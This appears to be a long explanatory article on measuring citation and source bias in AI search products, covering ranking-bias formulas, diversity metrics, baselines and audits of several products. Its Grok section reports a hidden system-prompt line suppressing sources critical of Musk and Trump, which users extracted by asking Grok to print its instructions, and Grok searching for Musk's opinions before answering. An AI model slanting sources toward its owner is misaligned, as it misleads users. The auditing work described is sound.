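### Bias in the pool and bias in the ranking

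A slanted set of results may come from the material available or from the way the system chose among it. Kulshrestha and colleagues separated the two with a subtraction:

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

*Input bias* is the unweighted average score of every item that matches the query. It is the slant a user would see, on average, if the system picked matching items at random. *Output bias* is the slant of the ranked list, with more weight given to items near the top. To calculate it, the team took the average score of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, then averaged those averages. In a list of five, the first item gets 46% of the weight and the last gets 4%.

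They applied this to 25 political queries on Twitter during a week in December 2015 that included one Republican and one Democratic presidential debate. Every ten minutes they saved the top 20 results without logging in. They collected the pool, more than 8.2 million tweets containing the search terms, through Twitter's streaming interface. On their scale, positive numbers indicate a Democratic lean.

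| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

The Sanders results leaned heavily Democratic mainly because the people tweeting about Sanders did. For Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic pool of tweets into Republican-leaning results. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets alone, the ranking bias for Bush was −0.46. A simple popularity rule could therefore have produced most of the effect, so the Bush results don't show that Twitter favoured Republicans.

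The same subtraction works for an agent whose log lists the retrieved pages. In the five-outlet example, the citations average −0.17 and the retrieved pages average −0.04, so the agent's selection accounts for −0.13, which is most of the slant. This is largely because the agent cited outlet A so often and never cited outlet E.

But an agent's own queries help determine the pool, and nobody can collect every matching web page the way Kulshrestha and colleagues collected tweets. The last two rows of the table show how much a query's wording can matter. Both queries refer to the same event, but their pools had different slants, and the ranking shifted the slant in opposite directions.

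### Diversity for a purpose

The measures so far describe a list but don't show whether it is a good one. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes *descriptive* diversity, which is variety of any kind, from *normative* diversity, which serves a social goal such as including different voices. A page with one story each on football, cooking and tax is descriptively diverse, even if all its political coverage comes from one party.

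*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) asked how much diversity is enough and proposed five normative measures for news recommenders. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five on a common scale. The auditor chooses a feature of the articles, such as which political parties they mention, and finds its distribution Q in the recommendations and P in some context. The distance between them is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the entropy H defined above:

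JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½(P + Q)

RADio uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. RADio normally gives less weight to items lower in the list. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) dropped this weighting because order didn't matter for its purpose, and an auditor could do the same for citations that have no clear ranking.

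The five measures differ in the feature and the context:

- *Calibration* compares the topics and reading difficulty of the recommendations with those of the user's past reading.
- *Fragmentation* compares the news events that different users see.
- *Activation* compares the emotional intensity of the recommendations with that of all available articles.
- *Representation* does the same for political viewpoints.
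- *Alternative voices* does the same for the balance between minority and majority speakers.

Whether a high score is desirable depends on what the news is for. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use four models of democracy from the media scholar Helberger. Under the *participatory* model, news should equip people to act as citizens, and viewpoints should appear in proportion to their share of the available coverage. Under the *deliberative* model, news should support reasoned debate and give each viewpoint equal space. Under the *critical* model, news should challenge existing injustices and give the most space to the views that usually get the least. The *liberal* model, in which news should support personal development and autonomy, has no target for viewpoints.

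Suppose each of the five outlets represents one viewpoint. Without a rank discount, the citations are 0.28 away from the retrieved pages, which matters to an auditor with a participatory goal, and 0.45 away from equal shares, which matters to one with a deliberative goal. Sometimes a large distance is the aim. *D-RDW* (2025) tested recommenders on a news collection and counted a large divergence from it as success, because the collection mentioned some parties much more than others.

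RADio treats categories as unrelated, so it counts replacing one left-wing party with another the same as replacing it with a far-right party. It also depends on automatic labels that can be crude. In their test on MSN News articles, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a named person as a minority voice if their software could not link the name to a Wikipedia page, which would include almost any eyewitness. Random selection gave the largest divergence on every measure in that test, which made it the best recommender by the critical model's targets for viewpoints and minority voices, though the team dismissed that conclusion.

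### Choosing a baseline

The measured slant of the Twitter results for "Donald Trump" depends on the baseline. The results averaged 0.29, which leans Democratic if the baseline is zero. They hardly lean at all compared with a random sample of all tweets that month, which averaged 0.30. Compared with only the tweets that mentioned Trump, they lean Democratic by 0.10.

**Equal shares** is the baseline built into the Gini coefficient and the effective number. It requires no outside data or judgement about quality, so it is convenient for tracking one system over time. It is a weak standard of fairness, because Reuters covers far more subjects than a local weekly and few readers would want an agent to cite them equally often. Equal shares are easier to defend for viewpoints than for outlets, but someone has to decide which viewpoints count.

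**What was published** on the subject is the natural baseline for testing whether the whole system, from crawler to answer, favours an outlet. It would also help with a problem in Makhortykh and colleagues' audit of Google and Bing, where left-leaning outlets may have published more of the coverage. But no complete list of relevant pages exists, and any news archive an auditor uses instead will have gaps. Volume is also a poor guide to merit. By this baseline, a site that posts fifty rewritten press releases a day should get more citations than a newspaper that publishes one investigation.

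Comparing citations with **what was retrieved** isolates the last step, the model's choice among the pages it received. This is the best baseline for questions about the model itself, but it does not measure bias in the search results, so if the search tool returned only one newspaper and the agent cited only that newspaper, it would show no bias.

**Another search product** that people actually use can serve as the reference. Minici and colleagues queried three AI models and Google News on 24 topics every evening for a week in May 2025. The difference between two products matters to someone switching between them, but the reference product has its own slant and rules. For example, Wikipedia never appeared in the Google News results, so any model that cited it looked unusual.

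The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion about political slant. Using data from the spring of 2025, Yang reported a pronounced liberal bias in the news citations of OpenAI's models, because left-leaning outlets far outnumbered right-leaning ones on a scale based on American audiences. Minici and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. The two studies used different questions and ratings, but both findings could be true even of identical data, since a model can cite mostly left-leaning outlets and still cite more right-leaning ones than Google News does.

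**An editorial standard** sets out what a good answer should cite before anyone looks at the results. An agent that cited only the FDA for the dose of semaglutide could meet the standard, although its effective number of outlets would be 1, the lowest possible. This baseline comes closest to what users need, but it is also the hardest to agree on. Even MBFC and Wikipedia's editors can differ on which sources are reliable, and for a contested political question, the dispute may be about which standard to use.

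Auditors can combine some of these baselines. Suppose outlet A published 20% of the relevant pages in the example. Its share of the citations is three times as large, and the increase splits into two steps:

60% / 20% = (40% / 20%) × (60% / 40%) = 2 × 1.5

The search tool doubled A's share, and the model then multiplied it by 1.5. An auditor who compared the citations only with the retrieved pages would miss the search tool's larger effect. If the auditor compared them only with the published pages, A's share would appear to triple, and the auditor might attribute the whole increase to the model. The model's effect is also the less certain of the two here. A model that picked 20 of the 100 retrieved pages at random would give A 12 or more citations about 4% of the time.

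## Counting the citations of AI search products

The first audits of AI search products counted citations without comparing them to a baseline. For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) took 48 popular Canadian searches about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media. They typed each one into Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. The 672 answers contained 3,448 citations to 355 domains. News sites received 21.8% of the citations, businesses 17.9%, government sites 16.5% and academic publishers 3.0%. On renewable energy, businesses received at least 40% of each product's citations, and Perplexity cited about 30 different company websites. The sources also included essay-writing services and a high-school biology assignment.

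Li and Sinnamon ran their searches from Canada, but 65% of the citations went to American sources, which they describe as geographic bias. They didn't run the same searches on an ordinary search engine, which might also have shown Canadians mostly American pages.

*The Dark Side of LLM-Powered Chatbots* (Kuai, Brantner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, in the week before Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. Researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden repeatedly gave Copilot four prompts in English, German, Swedish and both forms of written Chinese, always from clean browsers in one Swedish city, and collected 200 answers. According to the university's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025), Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media such as *The Economist* and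 the BBC, even when the prompt was in another language. Its Swedish answers cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking AI crawlers. Almost 40% of the citations to professional news media were misattributed, contained factual errors, or both.

A later study of Copilot in Australia had a similar result. *How AI is reshaping Australian news* (Bernardone, 2026) reports that Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected 434 of Copilot's news summaries, and only about one in five linked to Australian media. However, one of the seven prompts asked for the top global news stories, for which foreign outlets are a reasonable choice.

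### Which outlets the answers cite

In all these audits the researchers chose the questions. Yang instead used data from Search Arena, a website where people ask their own questions, see answers from two AI search models side by side and can vote for the better one. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 with 12 models, all search versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Perplexity's Sonar. The answers contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains.

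Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, while about 10% went to social media and 60% to domains that Yang did not classify. The findings on concentration, quality and political slant therefore concern a small part of what the models cited.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| News as a share of all citations | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Share of news citations going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
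| Left-leaning share of news citations | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning share of news citations | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality share of rated news citations | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

The first two rows, calculated from the totals for each model, show how a percentage can mislead. News made up a larger share of citations for OpenAI's models than for any other company's, but OpenAI's models cited so few pages that their average answer contained about half as many news links as Perplexity's. Perplexity's models also supplied 70% of all the citations, so any figure for the whole dataset mostly reflects their behavior.

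Each company's models cited a different news outlet most often. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, followed by the Associated Press with 12.2%, the *Financial Times* with 7.0% and Axios with 6.7%. Google's models most often cited indiatimes.com, which hosts the *Times of India*, but it received only 4.3% of their news citations. Perplexity's models most often cited the BBC, which received 3.2%.

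Yang compared the models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no outlet in common. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models were the most distinctive. Switching from a Gemini model to an OpenAI model would therefore have changed the outlets a user saw much more than switching between Gemini models. The cause could be the companies' training methods or their search tools, since models from one company may share both.

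### Comparisons with ordinary search

Minici and colleagues sent the same 24 topics to the developer versions of GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to Google News as a baseline, which Yang's data lacked. In a system prompt, they told each model to help a news reader by listing the ten latest articles in English, and then they asked for the latest news about a topic such as the Gaza war or sea-level rise. The team set the location to the United States and repeated the search on seven evenings in May 2025.

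| System | Links per answer | Different outlets per topic over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 9.9 | 11.1 |

The clearest result was for GPT-4o-Mini, which gave almost as many links as Google News but to little more than half as many outlets. It was also the only model to divide its links among outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did. Gemini linked to fewer outlets than Google News too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

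Chance variation between runs probably explains little of the gap. When Minici and colleagues repeated ten of the topics ten times with GPT-4o-Mini, the median Jaccard index between two sets of links was 0.8. Two lists of ten links have an index of about 0.8 when they share nine links.

All three models gave *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* less prominence than Google News did. Claude gave more prominence to official and campaigning organizations, including the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. A government's account of its own policy is not a substitute for independent reporting on it, though a reader might welcome a link to the original announcement.

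A much larger comparison seems to show the opposite. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI products (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode) and two search engines (Google and Bing). Most of the queries were searches trending in the United States in July and August 2025, or related questions that Google suggested. Of the domains that appeared, 37% came only from the AI products, 38% came from both kinds of product, and the rest came only from the search engines. The AI products' citations were also slightly less concentrated than the search engines' results, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

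Both studies can be right. In the larger study, an AI answer had an average of 4.3 links, compared with 10.3 for a page of search results. But different answers cited different sites, so together they cited a wide range of sites across tens of thousands of subjects, from sport to celebrities. Minici and colleagues instead asked for news on the same topics every evening, which gave the models many chances to cite the same outlets again.

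The small number of citations also weakens the evidence from the lower Gini coefficients. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines, and they cited the fewest sources. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. When a product cites few pages, many outlets receive one or two citations each, and these similar counts produce a low coefficient.

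The 37% figure also calls for caution because Zhang and colleagues recorded only the first page of Google and Bing results, so a site that always appeared on the second page counted as absent. Copilot supplied nearly half of the AI products' citations, so it may account for many of the domains that the search engines didn't show.

The overlap can be smaller still for a single question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked four AI systems 1,000 questions, such as which smartphones are the most reliable, and compared the cited domains with those in Google's top ten results. The average Jaccard index was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Short answers lower the index, but they can't fully explain these averages, because an answer that cited four domains, all of them among ten on Google's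 list, would score 40%. For more than half of the questions, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten.

In a separate test on consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found that the difference came partly from the kinds of sites cited. Social media and community sites made up 34% of Google's results, but only 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's.

### Reliability and AI-generated pages

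The news outlets that AI products cite are mostly reliable by the usual ratings. At least 89% of the rated news citations in Yang's data went to high-quality outlets. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini's outlets were rated higher for factual reporting than Google News's, and that Gemini's did not differ significantly from Google News's. But most of the sites that AI products cite are not news outlets and have no rating.

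In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked individual cited pages for AI-generated text. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the products' ordinary websites, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They extracted the text of 73% of these pages and ran it through Pangram, software that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages with extracted text as AI-generated or likely to be. Copilot had the highest rate, 27.8%, followed by Gemini with 14.7%, Perplexity with 9.4% and ChatGPT with 7.3%.

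The true rate could be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts written before ChatGPT existed, or on 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. But it did not flag about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all 105 were AI-generated, and Pangram missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages that were cited, the true rate would be about 23%.

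Excluding a few bad websites would not solve the problem, because the 25 most-cited domains supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Two thirds of the domains with any such page had just one. Pangram flagged pages even on well-known sites such as Reddit, the *Times of India* and PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. An audit that scored only the outlets would have missed many of these pages.

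An AI-generated page can still be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages' facts. They also did not run Pangram on ordinary search results for the same questions, so their audit shows that AI products cite AI-generated pages, but not whether such pages are more common among those citations than in Google results.

The audit also shows that these counts can go out of date quickly. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 pages per answer, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's search models in spring 2025. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the earlier figure does not come from the ChatGPT app.

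### The dispute over left-leaning citations

Political slant is the most contested of these findings. Fox News has reported complaints, including from the right-leaning Media Research Center, that chatbots rely on left-wing media. Academic audits partly support these complaints but reach different conclusions.

| Audit | Questions | Source of the leaning scores | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
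| Yang | Users' own, on any subject | American audiences | Left against right | Left-leaning outlets far outnumbered right-leaning ones |
| Minici and colleagues | Latest news on 24 topics | MBFC | Google News | GPT-4o-Mini and Claude further right, Gemini slightly further left |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trending searches and related or controversial questions | MBFC | Zero on the scale | All six AI products, Google and Bing left of zero |

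Differences between the models tested cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Yang tested versions of GPT-4o mini in the spring of 2025, and so did Minici and colleagues. In both audits, Google's models cited more left-leaning outlets than OpenAI's. The audits differ mainly in where they put the neutral point.

The third audit fits this explanation, because Google and Bing also fell to the left of zero. Another audit that Yang describes, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, fits it too. They connected GPT-4o to a news index, ran more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries, and found the results slightly less left-leaning than those of Google News. This comparison does not show whether Google itself favours the left.

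The leaning scores also inflate the imbalance. Yang's scores, which are based on American audiences, place the foreign outlets *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC on the left. These three account for about a quarter of the left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. Without them, there would still be more than 30 left-leaning citations for every right-leaning one.

MBFC's limited coverage can distort results too. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), MBFC ratings matched only 18.7% of the domains that Google's AI summaries cited. With so few domains rated, a few sites can dominate an average. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of the rated citations. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate about half of the scores from MBFC's broad categories.

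The subject of a question affects which outlets are useful for answering it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested GPT models with web search on political fact-checking and found that they tended to cite left-leaning outlets with high reliability ratings, with the fact-checking site PolitiFact cited most. A fact-checking site would be much less useful for answering a request for the latest news on tariffs.

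Yang tried to separate the effect of the question from that of the model by running a regression on 9,098 English answers that cited at least one news outlet. The regression estimated that 18.5% of news citations would be left-leaning and 2.5% right-leaning in the reference case, a Perplexity answer to an American asking for a recommendation. Differences between companies and topics were small by comparison. Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems rather than from what users ask. But the regression did not account for which articles were available on each subject, and its variables explained only 12% of the variation in left-leaning citations. One result may also reflect how outlets' leanings were scored. Answers to users in Russia and Mexico had about ten percentage points more left-leaning citations than answers to Americans, perhaps because they cited more foreign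 outlets.

A preference for reliable outlets could also produce a political imbalance. If right-leaning outlets have lower reliability ratings on average, a product that favours highly rated outlets will cite fewer of them, even if it does not select sources by political leaning. Critics may reply that the ratings are themselves biased, which citation counts cannot confirm or rule out.

Citations can also slant to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested an AI information service in Iceland and used a national survey to find out who reads each outlet. Of the citations to Icelandic news that the researchers could match to the survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and on average those audiences were to the right of the Icelandic population. In 287 answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and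 the country's most widely used news source.

Audits differ on whether describing the user to the model changes its sources. Minici and colleagues repeated their searches with 16 descriptions of the reader, which combined wealth, sex, age and left or right politics. None significantly changed the range of outlets, their slant or their reliability. The descriptions were only a few words in the system prompt, so a longer conversation might have had more effect. But in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a user's Republican identity or distrust of the media shifted an agent's citations to the right.

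Yang used Search Arena's votes to test whether users prefer answers that cite news outlets with a particular political leaning. In 1,534 comparisons, both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Yang used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how differences between two answers affect each one's chance of winning. Longer answers won more often, but the outlets' political leaning and quality had no significant effect. This doesn't show that users are indifferent to sources, because they may not have looked at the links before voting. Right-leaning outlets were also so rare that the votes contain almost no information about how users respond to them.

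### The model or the search tool

Even if everyone agreed on the baseline and the leaning scores, a count of citations could not identify the cause of a slant. Suppose that 12 of an agent's 20 citations go to one newspaper, and consider two ways this could happen:

| | Newspaper's pages retrieved | Newspaper's pages cited | Other pages retrieved | Other pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search tool favours the newspaper | 60 | 12 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
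| The model favours the newspaper | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |

In the first case, the model cites one in five search results, regardless of publisher, and the newspaper dominates the citations because the search tool returns so many of its pages. In the second, the search tool returns few of the newspaper's pages, but the model is six times as likely to cite one of them as one from any other publisher. The citations are identical in both cases, but a company that wanted to correct the imbalance would have to change its search tool in the first and its model in the second.

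Citations of the BBC illustrate the problem. In Yang's data, Perplexity's models cited the BBC more than any other news outlet, but OpenAI's models gave it only 0.8% of their news citations. In a February 2026 audit, Stanford HAI found no BBC links in the answers of GPT-4o-mini or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably because the BBC restricts AI crawlers. If a model never receives a BBC page, its citations can't be used to tell whether it would choose one.

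Knowing which search engine a product uses is not enough to separate the model's influence on citations from the search engine's. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched with Google, yet its citations had little overlap with Google's top ten results. Gemini may have reworded the questions or cited lower-ranked results instead. Even a full list of the pages it retrieved would not completely separate the two influences, because the model writes the queries.

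To find the cause, researchers have to test retrieval and the model's choice of sources separately. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) measured the balance of left- and right-leaning articles in the top ten results of several retrieval systems, before any language model had chosen among them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested the models' choices by swapping the outlet names attached to news stories. Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even when the stories leaned right.

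*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* gave its agent a fixed pool of articles so that differences between search results could not affect its citations. Some of the agent's answers still cited pages from outside the pool, so the analysis had to be repeated without them.

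## Bias toward particular people, from Elon Musk's posts to highly cited scholars

An audit that counts outlets can miss favouritism toward a person. If an agent cites a post by Elon Musk and a Reuters article about his opinions, the audit records one link to x.com and one to Reuters. The two best-documented cases come from Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, xAI. Ordinary users found both in 2025 by looking at Grok's instructions and searches.

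### The February instruction

On 23 February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of Grok's system prompt. VentureBeat reported that the prompt included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls said in the post, which Latin Times reproduced, that the line came from the part of the prompt that deals with search results. According to eWeek, a user found it by asking Grok to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources on who spreads the most disinformation on X.

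Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line in Grok's prompt was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). A former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, and outsiders cannot check who was responsible.

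An audit of Grok's citations could easily have missed the instruction to ignore certain pages, because the pages still cited can all look ordinary. To notice what was missing, the auditor would have needed a list of the retrieved pages, or answers to the same questions from before the change. Checking the answers for praise of Musk might not have worked either, because Walls briefly got Grok to criticize both men while the instruction was still in place.

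### The July searches

In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on the first attempt. Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict", then searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

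One user saw Grok look for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's posts and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok instead ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok also looked up Musk's posts when users asked about abortion and US immigration. These reports show that Grok searched for Musk's posts, but not how often.

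Willison had Grok print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. The prompt did not mention Musk, and nothing in either text told Grok to look for his views. Willison guessed that Grok searched for them because it had combined two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when users asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none and then, to align itself with the company, searched for what xAI or Musk had said.

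xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, xAI also wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

Counting citations would not have helped with Willison's question, because the whole answer was one word. Even in a longer answer, Musk's posts could have influenced the conclusion without being linked. Musk's name did appear in the search queries.

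Later evidence concerns loyalty to the company more than searches for Musk. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies about their own developers. A score of zero means a model treats stories about its own company like stories about others. Grok 4.20 scored highest in the study, at 0.183, while Grok 4.3 scored 0.130 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031. xAI may have stopped the searches for Musk's opinions without removing a general tendency to favour the company.

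### What a published prompt can prove

When a company publishes a product's system prompt, an auditor can read some of the product's instructions instead of guessing at them from its answers. Reading the prompt was enough to find the bias in February, but in July it would have suggested that Grok had no such bias, because the bias came from how the model reasoned about its own identity.

Prompts are strongest as evidence when the company confirms them, as Babuschkin did, because a model that prints its own instructions may leave lines out or invent them. xAI also publishes changes to Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so auditors can ask Grok the same questions before and after a dated change.

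Even a genuine prompt does not show how much effect each line has. On 8 July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That line could plausibly push Grok away from newspapers and toward posts on X. But the same prompt also included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides, which could have the opposite effect. An auditor would have to run the model with and without the line about media bias to measure its effect, much as Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions of OpenAI's models.

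### Which scholars and papers models name

A model can also favour people unconnected to its developer, simply because they are famous. Academic research is a good place to look for this because databases of publications and their authors give auditors a baseline.

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six models without web search to recommend physicists three times a day for a month, starting in December 2024. The requests included the most influential physicists, specialists in a field, people at a given career stage and "twins" of a named scholar. They compared the recommendations with the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS). Researchers based in the United States made up about 30% of the APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. All six models favoured senior researchers with many publications.

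Part of this bias comes from the questions. Someone who asks for the five most influential physicists wants eminent ones, so the average published physicist is a poor baseline. Requests for early-career researchers are a better test, and five of the six models were less accurate on them than on requests for senior researchers. But the models did not always choose eminent people. When Barolo and colleagues asked for twins of a randomly chosen physicist with a female name, the recommended scholars ranked near the middle of the APS population.

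In a follow-up, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models and compared two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search. With search, the lists of recommended scholars generally varied more from one request to the next. But within a list, the scholars' careers tended to be slightly more alike, and their genders and ethnicities, which the researchers inferred from names, were less diverse. The comparison cannot show whether the search results or Gemini's choices among them narrowed the lists.

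Models favour highly cited papers as well as famous people. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' real references.

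The gap in citations remained when the team compared the matched suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited real references from each paper. This comparison checked whether the gap arose because GPT-4o got the details of obscure papers wrong, leaving mostly famous ones after matching. GPT-4o had no search tool and relied on its training, so an agent that can look papers up may behave differently.

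In September 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared models with human authors more closely in *Citing Less Critically*. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps. The models saw the surrounding sentences and had to cite as many works as the author had. The papers GPT-5.1 cited to support a point had on average 3.6 times as many citations as the papers humans cited for that purpose. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratio was 4.5. The difference was much smaller for papers cited as a contrast, and the ones Claude 3.5 Haiku chose had fewer citations than the ones humans chose.

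Human authors cited their own work or that of a direct coauthor in 7% to 10% of cases, while no model did so in more than 1.6%. Some of these human citations may be favours to friends, but coauthors also tend to work on the same problems, so their papers may be the most relevant.

Liu and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 search the web for 599 of the gaps. In this sample, a third of the human citations contrasted with the cited work, compared with 10.9% of GPT-5.1's citations without search and 10.2% with it. Search did not make the model more critical, but the test did not measure whether it led the model to choose less famous work.

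Models can concentrate their citations on a few papers even when nothing on the page indicates fame. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on a single machine-learning technique, and let them cite at most ten. The papers kept their real titles and abstracts, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the journals and citation counts. The most-cited tenth of the pool received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random.

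Eight human experts, given some of the same sets, spread their citations about as evenly as random choice would. However, one person completed 41 of the 53 expert tasks, so we can conclude little about experts in general. The models may also have recognized some of the papers from their titles. Still, an audit for bias toward particular people could be misled, because an agent that keeps citing one scholar may be responding to how that scholar's abstracts read and not to the name.

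### A test for favouritism toward one person

No published study appears to have fully tested whether a search agent favours a particular person. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have tried several parts of it. It uses Musk and Grok as the example, but would work for any developer's chief executive.

The auditor starts with matched questions that differ in how relevant Musk is. One might be about Tesla, another about a war Musk has only commented on, and a third about something unconnected to him. The auditor should ask each contested question in both of Willison's wordings, "who do you support" and "who should one support". Other details, including the user's location, have to stay the same. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts set in Japan produced unusually uniform lists of highly productive scholars.

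For each run, the auditor counts the queries that name Musk or search his account, the retrieved pages by or about him, and the citations to those pages. Also counting mentions of Musk in the answer would catch his opinions when they appear without a link.

These counts need a comparison with equally relevant people. Raters who do not know the purpose of the audit could judge whose opinion would be useful for each question. Matching people on fame is harder, because few business leaders are as famous as Musk. Running the same questions on other companies' models helps, since Musk is famous to all of them:

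loyalty gap = (Musk's rate − comparison person's rate, in Grok) − (Musk's rate − comparison person's rate, in the other models)

Suppose Musk's name appears in Grok's first query in 30% of runs and the comparison person's in 5%, while the other models' rates are 12% and 4%. The loyalty gap is then 25 − 8, or 17 percentage points. First queries are especially useful because the model writes them before it has seen any search results. But all the models need the same search tools, or Grok may name Musk's account more often just because it can search X.

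*Corporate Loyalty* makes a similar comparison for companies. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) adds an outside standard by checking whether models rank their own developers' products higher than performance benchmarks justify, but no such benchmark exists for how much a person's opinion on a war should count.

Next, the auditor swaps the names, giving the agent saved search results that attribute the same statement to Musk in one version and to the comparison person in the other. *Prestige over merit* (2025) used this approach for peer review, submitting the same manuscript to GPT-4o-mini under 40 invented names and four institutions. To detect an instruction like the one from February, the auditor should also swap the names in critical articles. If the agent ignores an article accusing Musk of spreading misinformation but uses the same article about another executive, the name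 must be the cause.

Finally, the auditor repeats the test after removing the developer's identity from the system prompt, which for Grok 4 included the words "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". The auditor could also tell the model that another company built it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models either their true identity or a competitor's, and the models preferred whichever company matched the identity they were given. The same happened with an invented model, Kingo, and its invented developer, Ramp AI.

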